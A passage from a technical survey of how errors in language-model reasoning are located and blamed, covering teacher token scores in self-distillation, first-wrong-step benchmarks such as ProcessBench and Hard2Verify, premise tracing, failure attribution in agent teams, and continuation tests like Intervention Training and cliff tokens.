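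Kaur and colleagues compared the two teachers by having both score the same text. In an answer that reached the wrong result, the informed teacher gave the words "But wait" scores of −1.96 and −4.97, which means it assigned the second word a probability about 144 times lower than the student did. It gave positive scores to the continuation that dismissed the doubt. In another answer that reached the right result, it gave a "but" −12.70 and a "Maybe" −1.64. The teacher without the solution generally supported such words.

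A teacher that knows the solution can give "wait" a low score even after a wrong step, perhaps because the worked solution in its prompt goes straight to the result and it predicts more text of that kind. The effect is milder when the prompt shows only the final answer, which fits this explanation. A low score on "wait" in the blame map can therefore mark the word with which the student was about to find its mistake.

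The trained models also wrote fewer of these words. The smallest model's use of "wait" fell from 3.85 to 2.54 per 1,000 tokens with the informed larger teacher, but only to 3.79 with the teacher that saw only the question. Across all five self-taught models, checking words such as "verify" fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens. Backtracking words fell only from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens, but the average answer shrank from 19,395 tokens to 15,391, so it contained about a fifth fewer backtracking words.

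The harm appeared only at higher token limits. The trained students did as well as before or better with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but worse at 32,000 and above. Kaur and colleagues say they haven't shown that the drop in second thoughts caused the lower accuracy. Counting words is also a rough way to measure checking, since a model can reconsider a step without writing "wait".

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, try to repair the informed teacher. They describe a related fault, in which the student starts to justify its steps by citing a reference solution it can't see. Their method shifts the teacher's internal activity during scoring in two directions, one that makes it mention the reference less and one that makes it reconsider more. The student learns from the altered scores, but its own activity isn't shifted. Its rates of reconsidering and of citing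 an unseen reference returned to those of the original model, and it was more accurate than after ordinary self-distillation.

### Better teachers and worse students

The score compares the student with the teacher, so a token can score well without being good. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) gives an example with a single choice among three options.

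| Option | Reward | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | +1.79 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | −2.20 |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | +0.26 |

The teacher's expected reward is 0.325, higher than the student's 0.275. But the teacher also chooses the bad option more often than the student does, so that option gets a positive score. In a small, idealised training step, four fifths of the probability lost by the mediocre option goes to the bad one, and the student's expected reward falls.

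Something similar happens with real models. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics and trained it on scores from a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, which did slightly better on the tests. The student lost almost everything that reinforcement learning had taught it. Using the student's own earlier, much weaker version as the teacher had nearly the same effect. Reinforcement learning had improved the student by teaching it to write tokens that neither teacher would have written, so both teachers gave those tokens low scores.

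A teacher's token scores can distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well and still not help the student. In a related experiment, the same 7-billion-parameter teacher failed to improve another small student, yet a right answer from that student had a higher average score than a wrong one about 75% of the time. The figure was 73% for a smaller teacher that did improve the student.

### Choices whose cost appears later

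The scores described so far are local, because training adjusts each token using only the teacher's score for that token. This works for the plus sign, which the teacher scores low as soon as it appears. It works less well for a choice that looks harmless but leads to an error later. Suppose the student tracks the water in the tank minute by minute. The teacher may score this method well, but the student tends to make a mistake around the thirtieth minute, and local scores penalise only that mistake, not the choice of method that led to it.

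Agrawal and colleagues use a problem with two successive choices, each among $a$, $b$ and $c$, to prove that this can matter. The reward is 1 if the first choice is $b$ and 0 otherwise. The student and teacher both pick each option a third of the time at the first choice, so there is nothing to correct. Their probabilities for the second choice also match if the first was $b$ or $c$. After $a$, the teacher is much more likely to pick one option than the others, and the student can't fully match this because, by design, it must give $b$ and $c$ equal probability.

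Local training adjusts only the second choice. The first stays as it was, and the expected reward remains 1/3. Training on the whole sequence also counts the disagreement that a first choice of $a$ leads to. If $p$ is the probability of that choice, the total disagreement is

$$F(p) = p \log 3p + (1-p) \log \frac{3(1-p)}{2} + p \log 2.$$

The first two terms measure how far the student's first choice has moved from the teacher's. The last term is the disagreement that remains after $a$ even when the student has learned all it can. The sum is smallest at $p = 1/5$, which leaves $b$ and $c$ with 2/5 each, so the expected reward rises to 2/5.

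The proof shows that local credit can miss the effect of an early choice, but it is weaker evidence that whole-sequence credit is better. The teacher in the example gets a reward of only 1/3. The student gets more by avoiding a situation in which the two disagree, which helps only because the reward is on $b$. If the reward had been on $a$, the same training would have lowered the reward from 1/3 to 1/5.

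Experiments have given mixed results on whether to pass later disagreement back to earlier tokens. In a test on materials-science questions, Agrawal and colleagues found that their method did better throughout training when it did so. Thinking Machines also tried letting later scores count but saw no improvement, so they kept the local version. Passing disagreement back also makes the map of a single answer less precise, because "Net rate: 8" is then partly blamed for the plus sign that follows it. A person looking at one answer can't average this out over many attempts, as training can.

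Long answers also make the scores less reliable. Li and colleagues cut off student answers of more than 16,000 tokens at different points and had the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 2 points higher. Some decline is natural, since little may remain to be decided that late in an answer. But if the teacher can hardly do better than the student from a given point, its scores for what the student writes next are doubtful. In training, answers of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens gave the best results. With a limit of 15,000, training became unstable, first at the ends of the answers and then progressively earlier.

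## How well critics find the first wrong step

A critic's edits or a teacher's scores can locate an error only if the model can tell where the answer went wrong. A model can know that an answer is wrong, and even correct it, without finding the error. For example, anyone who knows that the tank takes 40 minutes to fill can reject 24 and solve the problem again without noticing the mistaken plus sign. Since 2023, researchers have measured these abilities separately, mostly by asking models to name the first wrong step.

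### Finding and fixing

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of 2,186 step-by-step answers by Google's PaLM 2. The tasks were simple, such as sorting words, tracking swapped objects and closing brackets in the right order. People without special expertise marked the first mistake in four of the five tasks, and a program marked most of the answers in the bracket task. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.979 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect.

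Models of the time did much worse. The best, GPT-4, gave the exact location, or correctly reported no mistake, in 52.87% of cases.

Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the correct location of the mistake. The model kept the steps before it, wrote a different version of the wrong step and continued from there. For comparison, the researchers repeated this from randomly chosen locations. The table shows how many wrong answers became right.

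| Task | Average steps | Correct location given | Random location given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Restarting from the correct location was 1.7 to 3.5 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as restarting from a random one, though most wrong answers stayed wrong. Random locations probably helped because restarting anywhere before the mistake also keeps only correct steps. In four of the tasks, restarting from the correct location also made 7% to 11% of right answers wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculated that the procedure would raise accuracy at tracking objects to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% if it started at 99%.

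"Fixing" here means trying again from a correct opening, which takes the same skill as solving the problem. A critic that writes corrections can also succeed without finding the error, by solving the problem itself or copying from a reference solution. A high rate of successful corrections is therefore weak evidence that the blame map is accurate.

### Scores on mathematics

ProcessBench, the test by Zheng and colleagues, has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. The critic must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score is

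$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c},$$

where $a_e$ is the share of flawed solutions in which it names exactly the right step, and $a_c$ is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A critic that accepts everything has $a_e = 0$ and scores zero. One that finds half the errors and never raises a false alarm scores 67 out of 100.

The table gives results from 2024 for the four sources of problems, with the easiest on the left.

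| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Every model scored lower on harder problems, but o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, dropped the least. Scores on the easiest problems were already above 90, so ProcessBench left little room to distinguish later models.

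Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a harder test, *Hard2Verify*, from 80 recent competition problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, mostly to problems without a short answer to check. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. The critics also labelled every step, and the table gives two scores for those labels, both calculated with the ProcessBench formula.

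| Critic | Is the whole solution sound? | Where is the first error? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 7.3 |

All five models were much better at noticing that a solution had an error than at finding it. Scores also depended on how the task was posed. GPT-5 scored only 69.7 when it had to name the first error directly, without labelling each step. Llama scored 2.5 on that direct version, compared with 58.0 on ProcessBench.

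Weak critics failed mainly because they approved nearly every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step. Such a critic would not edit the step, so the error would go unmarked.

Longer reasoning helped more than repeated attempts. The small model gpt-oss-20B scored 70.9 for labelling steps at its highest reasoning setting and 59.7 at its lowest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 low-effort attempts made almost no difference. Voting among critiques, which removed many bad edits in grammar correction, may therefore help less with errors that take careful reasoning to see.

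The *Hard2Verify* scores date from October 2025, and models have since become far better at mathematics, so 75.7 is best treated as a minimum for current critics. Some results from 2026 still show a gap between judging steps and locating the first error. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test on models that use tools, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) reports that leading models missed critical errors in advanced proofs, and that a model's skill at writing proofs did not reliably predict its skill at checking them. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that false proofs in a formal style are a particular problem. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends this kind of test to physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and logic.

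### What a reference solution adds

On ProcessBench, the critic gets only the problem and the solution it is checking. Critics that write minimal edits often get a reference solution too, which immediately shows whether the final answer is wrong. The reference should also help them find the error, but probably not as much.

The experience of human annotators supports this. Zheng and colleagues hired experts with doctoral-level mathematics, but they hesitated over hard problems they were unsure how to solve, which made their labeling slower and less reliable. The researchers then gave them reference solutions, but the experts still often disagreed. Three experts labeled each solution at first, and up to five did if the first three differed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that never got three matching labels. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first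 three experts had agreed on only 47.8%.

Part of the difficulty is that a student may not follow the same path as the reference. Suppose a student answers the tank problem like this:

> The time to pour in 240 litres is 240 / 8 = 30. Meanwhile, 30 × 2 = 60 litres leak out. The time to replace them is 60 / 8 = 7.5. The answer is 37.5.

A reference solution makes it obvious that 37.5 is wrong, but it may also lead a critic to blame the wrong step. An annotator who has just read the net-rate solution may blame the first step for ignoring the leak, even though that step is true and the method works if the student continues it. More water leaks during the extra 7.5 minutes, replacing it takes another 1.875 minutes, and so on. The sum 30 + 7.5 + 1.875 + … is exactly 40. On this reading, the student's only error was stopping too soon, at the end.

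### Separating an error from its consequences

A first-wrong-step label marks only the first error, whereas an edit map marks the error and its consequences without distinguishing them. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) separates errors from their consequences with a method called PARC, which records each step's premises, meaning the earlier steps it depends on.

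A step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to check it. A model receives the question, the steps so far and the next step, and lists all of the next step's premises at once. Three of the larger models found between 89% and 98% of the premises this way. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried having the model judge each pair of steps separately. This took more computation and produced more false premises, because the model often included steps that mattered only indirectly.

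The model then checks each step twice, once for mathematical errors in the step by itself and once for logical errors given only the premises. A step that fails either check has an error of its own, which Mukherjee and colleagues call a native error. If a step passes both checks but has a wrong premise, a program labels it an accumulation, or carried-over, error.

In the tank answer, the first step has no earlier steps to depend on, so the model has to check it against the question.

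| Step | Depends on | Does it follow? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net rate: 8 + 2 = 10 | Question | No, a leak reduces the rate | Native error |
| Time: 240 / 10 = 24 | Question and net rate | Yes | Carried-over error |
| Answer: 24 | Time | Yes | Carried-over error |

The consistent repair of this answer had five marks of equal weight. Removing the marks in carried-over steps would leave two, on the plus sign and the first 10. To separate those two, the student would have to write its choice of operation and its calculation as different steps. PARC can also find more than one native error. If the student had gone on to write 240 / 10 = 25, that step would also be a native error, but a first-wrong-step label would not mark it.

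Mukherjee and colleagues compared PARC with a model that classified each step directly after seeing all the earlier ones. The table gives the share of steps classified correctly in wrong answers to grade-school problems.

| Model | What it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Carried-over errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | All earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| | Premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
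| GPT-4o | All earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| | Premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The improvement on native errors suggests that irrelevant text distracts a critic. The larger improvement on carried-over errors probably comes in large part from the program, which labels them automatically once the model has found the original error. If the model misses the original error, the errors that follow from it also look correct.

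PARC also raises more false alarms: on correct solutions to the harder MATH problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%. Another model, o1-preview, produced the labels used for scoring, and a manual check of 71 samples found problems with the error labels in 5.

Some errors look reasonable when the student makes them and only cause visible trouble later. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called PRO for these errors. PRO checks whether the preceding text supports a step and whether the next step can build on it. It then rewrites each suspect step and checks whether the later contradiction disappears.

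On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, PRO found 76.8% of the errors with Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 68.6% for PARC and 65.7% for a single reading of the whole solution. With the stronger DeepSeek-V3.2, PRO and a single reading each found 80.7% of the errors, but PRO raised fewer false alarms, accepting 95.3% of the error-free solutions compared with 79.3% for the single reading.

Finding errors is harder in long chains of reasoning. In number puzzles of increasing size, PRO's accuracy with Llama 3.3 fell from 98.4% on the smallest to 56.5% on the largest. Accuracy also depends on the subject. In medical reasoning, none of the methods found more than 45% of the errors with any of the four models tested.

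### Models that look for their own errors

A student that could find its own errors wouldn't need a separate critic. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) studies whether dividing the reasoning into steps makes this easier. In its method, Thought-ICS, the model writes one complete step at a time, such as a single calculation or deduction. If the answer is wrong, the model reads its numbered steps and names the first one it can't justify. A program deletes everything from that step onward, and the model tries again from there.

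For comparison, the researchers joined the same steps into continuous text and had the model quote the wrong passage. They tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of attempts left an opening without errors when the steps were numbered, compared with 17% to 67% when the text was continuous. Since the reasoning was the same in both versions, the advantage must come from the marked steps or from naming a number instead of quoting a passage. For a blame map, it might help to have the critic choose a step first and then the words within it.

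These figures are more lenient than exact location scores, because a model that cuts its answer too early also leaves an opening without errors. The "true" locations came from three Claude models rather than from people, and all three models agreed in 68% of cases.

A model reached the right answer 2.7 times as often when it restarted from an error-free opening as when it restarted from one containing an error. Some of this difference may be due to problem difficulty, since a model that can find its error in a problem is probably also more likely to solve it.

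Samanta and colleagues report a gain from self-correction of 15% to 31% when the model is reliably told that its answer is wrong. The December 2026 revision of *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* lowered this from the 20% to 40% given in the conference abstract. Without that information, models have to judge their own answers. They flagged 75.7% of the wrong ones and accepted 74.9% of the right ones. The full procedure then corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and changed 3.9% of the initially right ones to wrong.

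For models working alone, recognising that an answer is wrong is a serious obstacle in itself, and Samanta and colleagues consider it the main one. A critic with a reference solution or a checking program avoids most of that problem but still has to find the error.

### Failures in teams of agents

Errors are even harder to locate when several agents work on a task together. An agent is a model that takes actions such as searching the web or running code. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents in the Who&When dataset. For each run, the critic has to name the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step.

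Their definition of a decisive step imagines a correction. Take a mistaken step $t$ in a failed run, replace it with a correct action and adjust the later steps to match. If the run would then succeed, $\Delta_t = 1$, and otherwise $\Delta_t = 0$. Several steps may qualify, so the decisive one is the earliest:

$$t^{*} = \min\{\,t : \Delta_t = 1\,\}.$$

In the tank answer, correcting the step with the wrong sign gives 40, but so does correcting only the final number in the last step. Both steps therefore qualify, and the sign error is the decisive one only because it comes first, as in the first-wrong-step convention.

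The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On the one hand-designed team, the best step accuracy was 8.77%. Zhang and colleagues generally average over tests in which the critic knew the task's right answer and tests in which it didn't, so these figures don't show how much knowing the answer helps.

People found the task hard too. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 runs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, which they then discussed until they agreed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experts judged what correcting a step would have done, without rerunning the agents to check.

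Several larger or more detailed datasets have followed, and *CatchBench* (2026) lists many of them. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 486 failed runs by hand. At least two agreed on 98.2% of the runs from one source, which averaged 29 steps, and on 91.9% of the programming runs, which averaged 120 steps.

Newer tests also allow for some uncertainty about where the error is. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports both exact accuracy and accuracy with nearby steps counted as correct. *DeFA* (2026) does the same, and notes that some runs have more than one acceptable answer.

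A high location score can also be misleading if errors tend to occur in the same place. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) examined 116 flawed runs by AI systems doing scientific work and found that the first error was in the first step in 68.1% of them. A critic that always named the first step would get that score without reading anything. Decisive errors also tend to come early in Who&When, according to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), but the *TRAJDEBUG* annotators often placed them in the middle or later. A location score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for the best fixed guess.

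### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers can largely avoid disputes over the right location by planting the error themselves, as they do with bugs in code. PRMBench, a test from 2025, has a model insert errors into correct mathematics solutions. According to *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), these include redundant steps, invalid steps and missing conditions. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reverse the minimal edit by having a model change only a few tokens of a correct solution to introduce an error, such as a miscalculation.

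Planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions and adjust the later steps to match. When GPT-4o then classified the steps of grade-school solutions with all the earlier text in view, it got 75.3% right in solutions with planted errors and 53.8% in solutions with natural ones. All the models they tested did better on planted errors on average. One possible reason is that a planted error interrupts otherwise sound reasoning, while a natural one may come from a misunderstanding that affects the whole answer. Pandit and colleagues avoided planted errors in *Hard2Verify* because such errors may not resemble the mistakes models really make.

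Knowing where an error was planted also doesn't prove that it caused the failure. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When described in *ReCast* (2026), addresses this with 12,326 examples in which an error planted in a successful run made it fail. These examples are much better evidence than an annotator's opinion, though they cover only the kinds of error researchers thought to plant.

Labels for natural errors still depend on the people who assign them and the solution they have in mind. Discarding disputed cases makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the test easier. The 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded would include many like the 37.5-minute answer, where experts can reasonably blame different steps. A critic that corrects a student's answers during training has to mark something in those cases too, and its ProcessBench score doesn't measure how well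 it does so.

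## Whether the marked step caused the failure

Even when a critic correctly identifies the first wrong step, that step may not be why the answer failed. The student might usually correct the mistake, or might have failed even without it. Researchers can check with a continuation test, in which they keep the answer up to some point, let the student finish it many times, and count how often the student succeeds.

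### False steps and costly steps

The value of an opening is the success rate of its continuations. The advantage of a step is the change in value when the student adds it:

$$A(s) = V(\text{opening} + s) - V(\text{opening}).$$

(GRPO uses the same word for the score of a whole answer.) Suppose a more careful student tries the tank problem and begins in one of three ways.

| First step | True? | How often the student writes it | Value afterwards | Advantage |
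|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the leak | Yes | 50% | 96% | +23 points |
| Add the leak | No | 30% | 70% | −3 points |
| Track the water minute by minute | Yes | 20% | 20% | −53 points |

The value before the first step is the average of the three outcomes, 73%. Adding the leak gives 24 minutes, but this student usually checks its result, sees that the tank would take 240 / 8 = 30 minutes even without a leak, and starts again. The false step is therefore almost harmless. Tracking the water minute by minute is valid but takes 40 lines. With a 4% chance of a slip on each line, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.96⁴⁰, or about 20%.

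A slip by the student in line 31 matters, because the value has risen to about 66% after 30 correct lines. But a critic that marks only the slip misses the 53 points lost through the choice of method, as do a teacher's local scores.

Advantage has a blind spot of its own. The value before a step already allows for the chance $p$ that the student will write that step, so

$$A(s) = (1 - p)\,(V_s - V_{\text{other}}),$$

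where $V_s$ is the value after the step and $V_{\text{other}}$ the average value after the alternatives. The original student wrote the plus sign three times out of four. If its value is 2% after a plus and 98% after a minus, the advantage of the plus is 0.25 × (−96), or −24 points. If the student always wrote the plus, the advantage would be zero, even though the sign ruined every answer.

Letting a model retry a step can fail to reveal that the step caused the failure, if the model nearly always makes the same choice there. *PivotOPD* (2026) shows this with agents that take many turns to complete a task. At the turns where failed runs went wrong, the model typically gave its mistaken action a probability of 0.999. The success rate was about the same when the runs were replayed unchanged (8.2%) as when the model chose again at the critical turn (6.9%). Forcing the correct action raised it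 to around 60%, so the mistake mattered a great deal.

### Intervention Training

Replacing a frequent mistake is therefore a better way to test whether it caused the failure. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Intervention Training. The critic is the student itself, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which gets a reference solution along with its failed answer.

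The critic checks every step against the reference and picks the first critical error, which the prompt defines as a false statement or invalid inference that disrupts the reasoning and that the answer never corrects. This should exclude harmless mistakes like the careful student's plus sign, though the critic decides by reading the answer, not by testing continuations. The critic then writes one step to replace the error. The researchers keep the text before the error, append the new step, and let the student continue from there.

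The replacement is short, usually under 200 tokens in an answer of nearly 7,000, but it can change much more than the error. Under its prompt, the critic may not give the final answer, but it must revise any replacement that is "missing any key insights necessary to solve the problem".

One published example concerns an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating pattern. The question asks for the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms. The student claimed that a finite number of blocks would force the sequence to repeat, and concluded that the number must be infinite. The claim is false, and the critic marked it. But the critic's replacement also mentioned the Fibonacci word, a non-repeating sequence of zeros and ones with exactly $k + 1$ different blocks of length $k$. The replacement passed the check because it didn't contain the right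 answer, 2,026, but the student only had to add 1 to 2,025 to get it.

### The 334 unsolved problems

Yang and colleagues ran the continuation test on 334 competition problems that the student had failed in all of 128 earlier attempts.

| The student continues from | Problems solved at least once | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 40 | 0.0984% |
| The text before the blamed step | 31 | 0.0726% |
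| The same text with the blamed step | 29 | 0.0713% |
| The same text with a replacement written without the reference | 47 | 0.171% |
| The same text with a replacement written with the reference | 80 | 1.56% |
| The same text with a larger model's replacement, written with the reference | 101 | 2.87% |

Deleting the blamed step lowered the success rate by only 0.0013 percentage points, which is less than one success in the whole experiment. *InT* reports 32 continuations per problem, or 10,688 for each row, but the success rates can't be based on that number. Solving 31 problems takes at least 31 successes, and 31 out of 10,688 is 0.29%, which is higher than the reported rate. The rates would roughly fit 128 continuations per problem, but even then the difference would be only about half a success.

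This result doesn't show that the blamed step was harmless. The step may have been enough to ruin the answer, but the student's success rate from the opening before it was only 0.0726%, so the step could lower that rate by at most 0.0726 percentage points (a floor effect). The earlier steps, which the critic had judged correct, don't seem to have helped, since the student did slightly better when it started from the question alone.

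The replacement multiplied the success rate by about 22. A replacement written without the reference multiplied it by only 2.4, so most of the improvement depends on information from the reference. That information may help most where the student went wrong. Inserting the same replacement somewhere else, such as at the start of the answer, would test this directly.

The nearest comparison in *InT* is between replacing the blamed step and giving a hint, which is a passage from the first third of the reference solution. On 176 problems, attempts continuing from the text before the blamed step succeeded 2.38% of the time with a hint, 3.05% with a replacement and 4.62% with both. The hints were at a disadvantage because the researchers had chosen problems on which 16 earlier attempts with hints had failed. Even so, the success rate with hints, which weren't written to fix the blamed step, was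 nearly as high as with replacements, though attempts with hints solved only 11 of the problems, compared with 18 for replacements.

The floor matters less on somewhat easier problems. In an earlier experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 235 problems. The student succeeded 0.97% of the time from the question alone, 2.37% from the text before the blamed step, and 3.72% when the replacement step was added. Yang and colleagues conclude that locating the mistake is useful by itself. The result shows that the text before the blamed step helped. But there is no figure for continuing from the blamed step, so how much that step hurt is unknown, and stopping the text a few steps earlier might have worked as well.

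### What the student learns from the replacements

For training, the researchers collected replacements for 4,048 difficult problems. In 1,076 of them (27%), at least one of 32 continuations succeeded. The other 2,972 are ambiguous, because the critic may have blamed the wrong step or written a poor replacement, or the problem may have been too hard for the student even with help. Even the successes show only that the student can succeed with the replacement, not that the original step caused its earlier failure.

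The student then learned to write the opening followed by the replacement, without the rest of the successful answer. On 235 problems used to compare versions of the training, its success rate was 7.71%. Leaving out the opening reduced this to 2.87%, probably because the student began its answers differently and rarely reached a point where the replacement was relevant. Including the rest of the answer reduced it to 2.31%.

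After this stage, the student trained with GRPO on outcome rewards. The table shows its score on 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level questions, and its average score across this test and three other competition tests. Two of the four tests count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 11.7% | 25.1% |
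| GRPO | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| GRPO with hints | 16.9% | 29.9% |
| Imitating reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6% | 21.2% |
| Imitating complete rewrites, then GRPO | 15.5% | 28.7% |
| Intervention Training, then GRPO | 25.6% | 34.9% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, but GRPO alone accounts for nearly 12 of them. The remaining 2 points amount to less than one problem. The average gain over GRPO alone across the four tests, 3 points, is stronger evidence.

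The complete rewrites did about 6 points worse than single replacements, even though the same model wrote both with the same references. One likely reason is that an answer with a single replaced step consists mostly of the student's own words, so imitating it changes the student less. The student also learned more from texts to which it already assigned high probability, which supports this explanation, though Yang and colleagues caution that the correlation may not be causal. If the explanation is right, small edits can be good training material even when the step they replace didn't cause the failure.

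### Influential steps that are not mistakes

Other researchers begin with the continuation test. They look for the places where the success rate changes, then ask what the student wrote there.

Microsoft used this approach to train its Phi-4 model. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) calls a token pivotal if it changes the success rate sharply, by at least 20 percentage points in its main example. To find such tokens, a program measures the success rate at both ends of a stretch of text. If the difference is large enough, it divides the stretch in two and repeats the measurement on each part until it reaches single tokens. Finding the plus sign in the tank answer would take about five more measurements. The search can miss a pivotal token if the success rate falls and then recovers within the same stretch.

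The report says that pivotal tokens "often are not actual mistakes". In one example, the model could validly either cross-multiply an equation or multiply both sides by each denominator, but it succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied. Microsoft trained the model to prefer the more reliable token at such points, using DPO on pairs that differed in one token. With this stage added to its other preference training, the model's score rose from 52.4% to 56.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 77.6% to 80.4% on the MATH benchmark. So a student can learn from influential choices that a critic looking for errors would not mark.

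In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied whole sentences. They chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong answer to each. For every sentence, they compared 100 continuations that kept it with 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they used only continuations whose next sentence differed in meaning from the original. This helps detect mistakes that the model makes often, but if the model writes a step 999 times in 1,000, there would be almost no continuations left to compare.

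Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt changed the final answers more than calculations did. In one answer, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three bits. The success rate fell while the model pursued this idea, then rose steeply at sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. That led to the right answer, 19. Sentence 13 changed the method without correcting the mistake, which the model didn't explain until sentence 66.

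*Thought Branches* (2025) adds that a model often brings back an idea after researchers remove it. If they delete "8 + 2 = 10" from the tank answer, the student may write two lines later that the total flow is 10 litres a minute. A single deletion then makes the idea look unimportant, so *Thought Branches* also measures a sentence's effect using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

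Models can often recover from false steps. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) put a corrupted step into successful answers and let the model continue. A step scored near 1 if corrupting it consistently made the answer fail. The average score was 0.41 for the original answers to ten questions and 0.88 after the researchers removed the dispensable steps.

### Tokens at which the success rate falls

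Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements so far in *Cliff Tokens*. They ran 64 continuations after each token in 1,610 answers by seven small models, stopping early when an answer seemed beyond recovery. They call a token a cliff token if the continuations' success rate drops there by more than 10 percentage points plus an allowance for chance, in practice at least 18 points.

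A cliff, a token at which the model's success rate drops sharply, is sometimes the error itself. One model's success rate collapsed while it was factorising 1,092 (2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13), when it wrote a 7 instead of the 3. In another answer, the rate fell at two tokens, from 69% to 34% and later from 44% to 16%, but neither was the miscalculated number. The model then wrote "But wait", corrected its arithmetic and got the right answer. Of the 358 answers with at least one cliff, 32.4% ended correctly.

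In the wrong answers, removing the first cliff token and continuing from there generally raised the success rate. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, continuations succeeded 60% of the time when they started just before the token and 23% when they started just after it. Ko and colleagues used fresh continuations for this comparison, so the difference isn't an artifact of the search that selected the tokens.

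However, many individual cliffs are probably false alarms. About 29% of the 709 cliff tokens are "deterministic", meaning the model gave them a probability above 99%. By the formula for advantage, such a token can't lower the success rate by more than 1 point, because nearly all continuations from just before it contain the same token anyway. An apparent drop of 18 points or more must therefore come from chance or inconsistent measurements. Chance is a plausible explanation because, when the true success rate is about 50%, two measurements of 64 continuations each will differ enough to count as a cliff for roughly 3 tokens in every 1,000, and an answer can have hundreds of tokens.

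Ko and colleagues trained three models to avoid cliff tokens and found that training on the deterministic ones helped least. They suggest that training can hardly change such confident choices. There may also have been little to learn from these tokens if the drops weren't real.

This evidence consists mostly of examples and the word "often" in the Phi-4 report, so it doesn't give a reliable figure for how often influential steps are errors. It does show that an influential step can be correct and that a false step can have no influence on the outcome.

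### Failures with no decisive step

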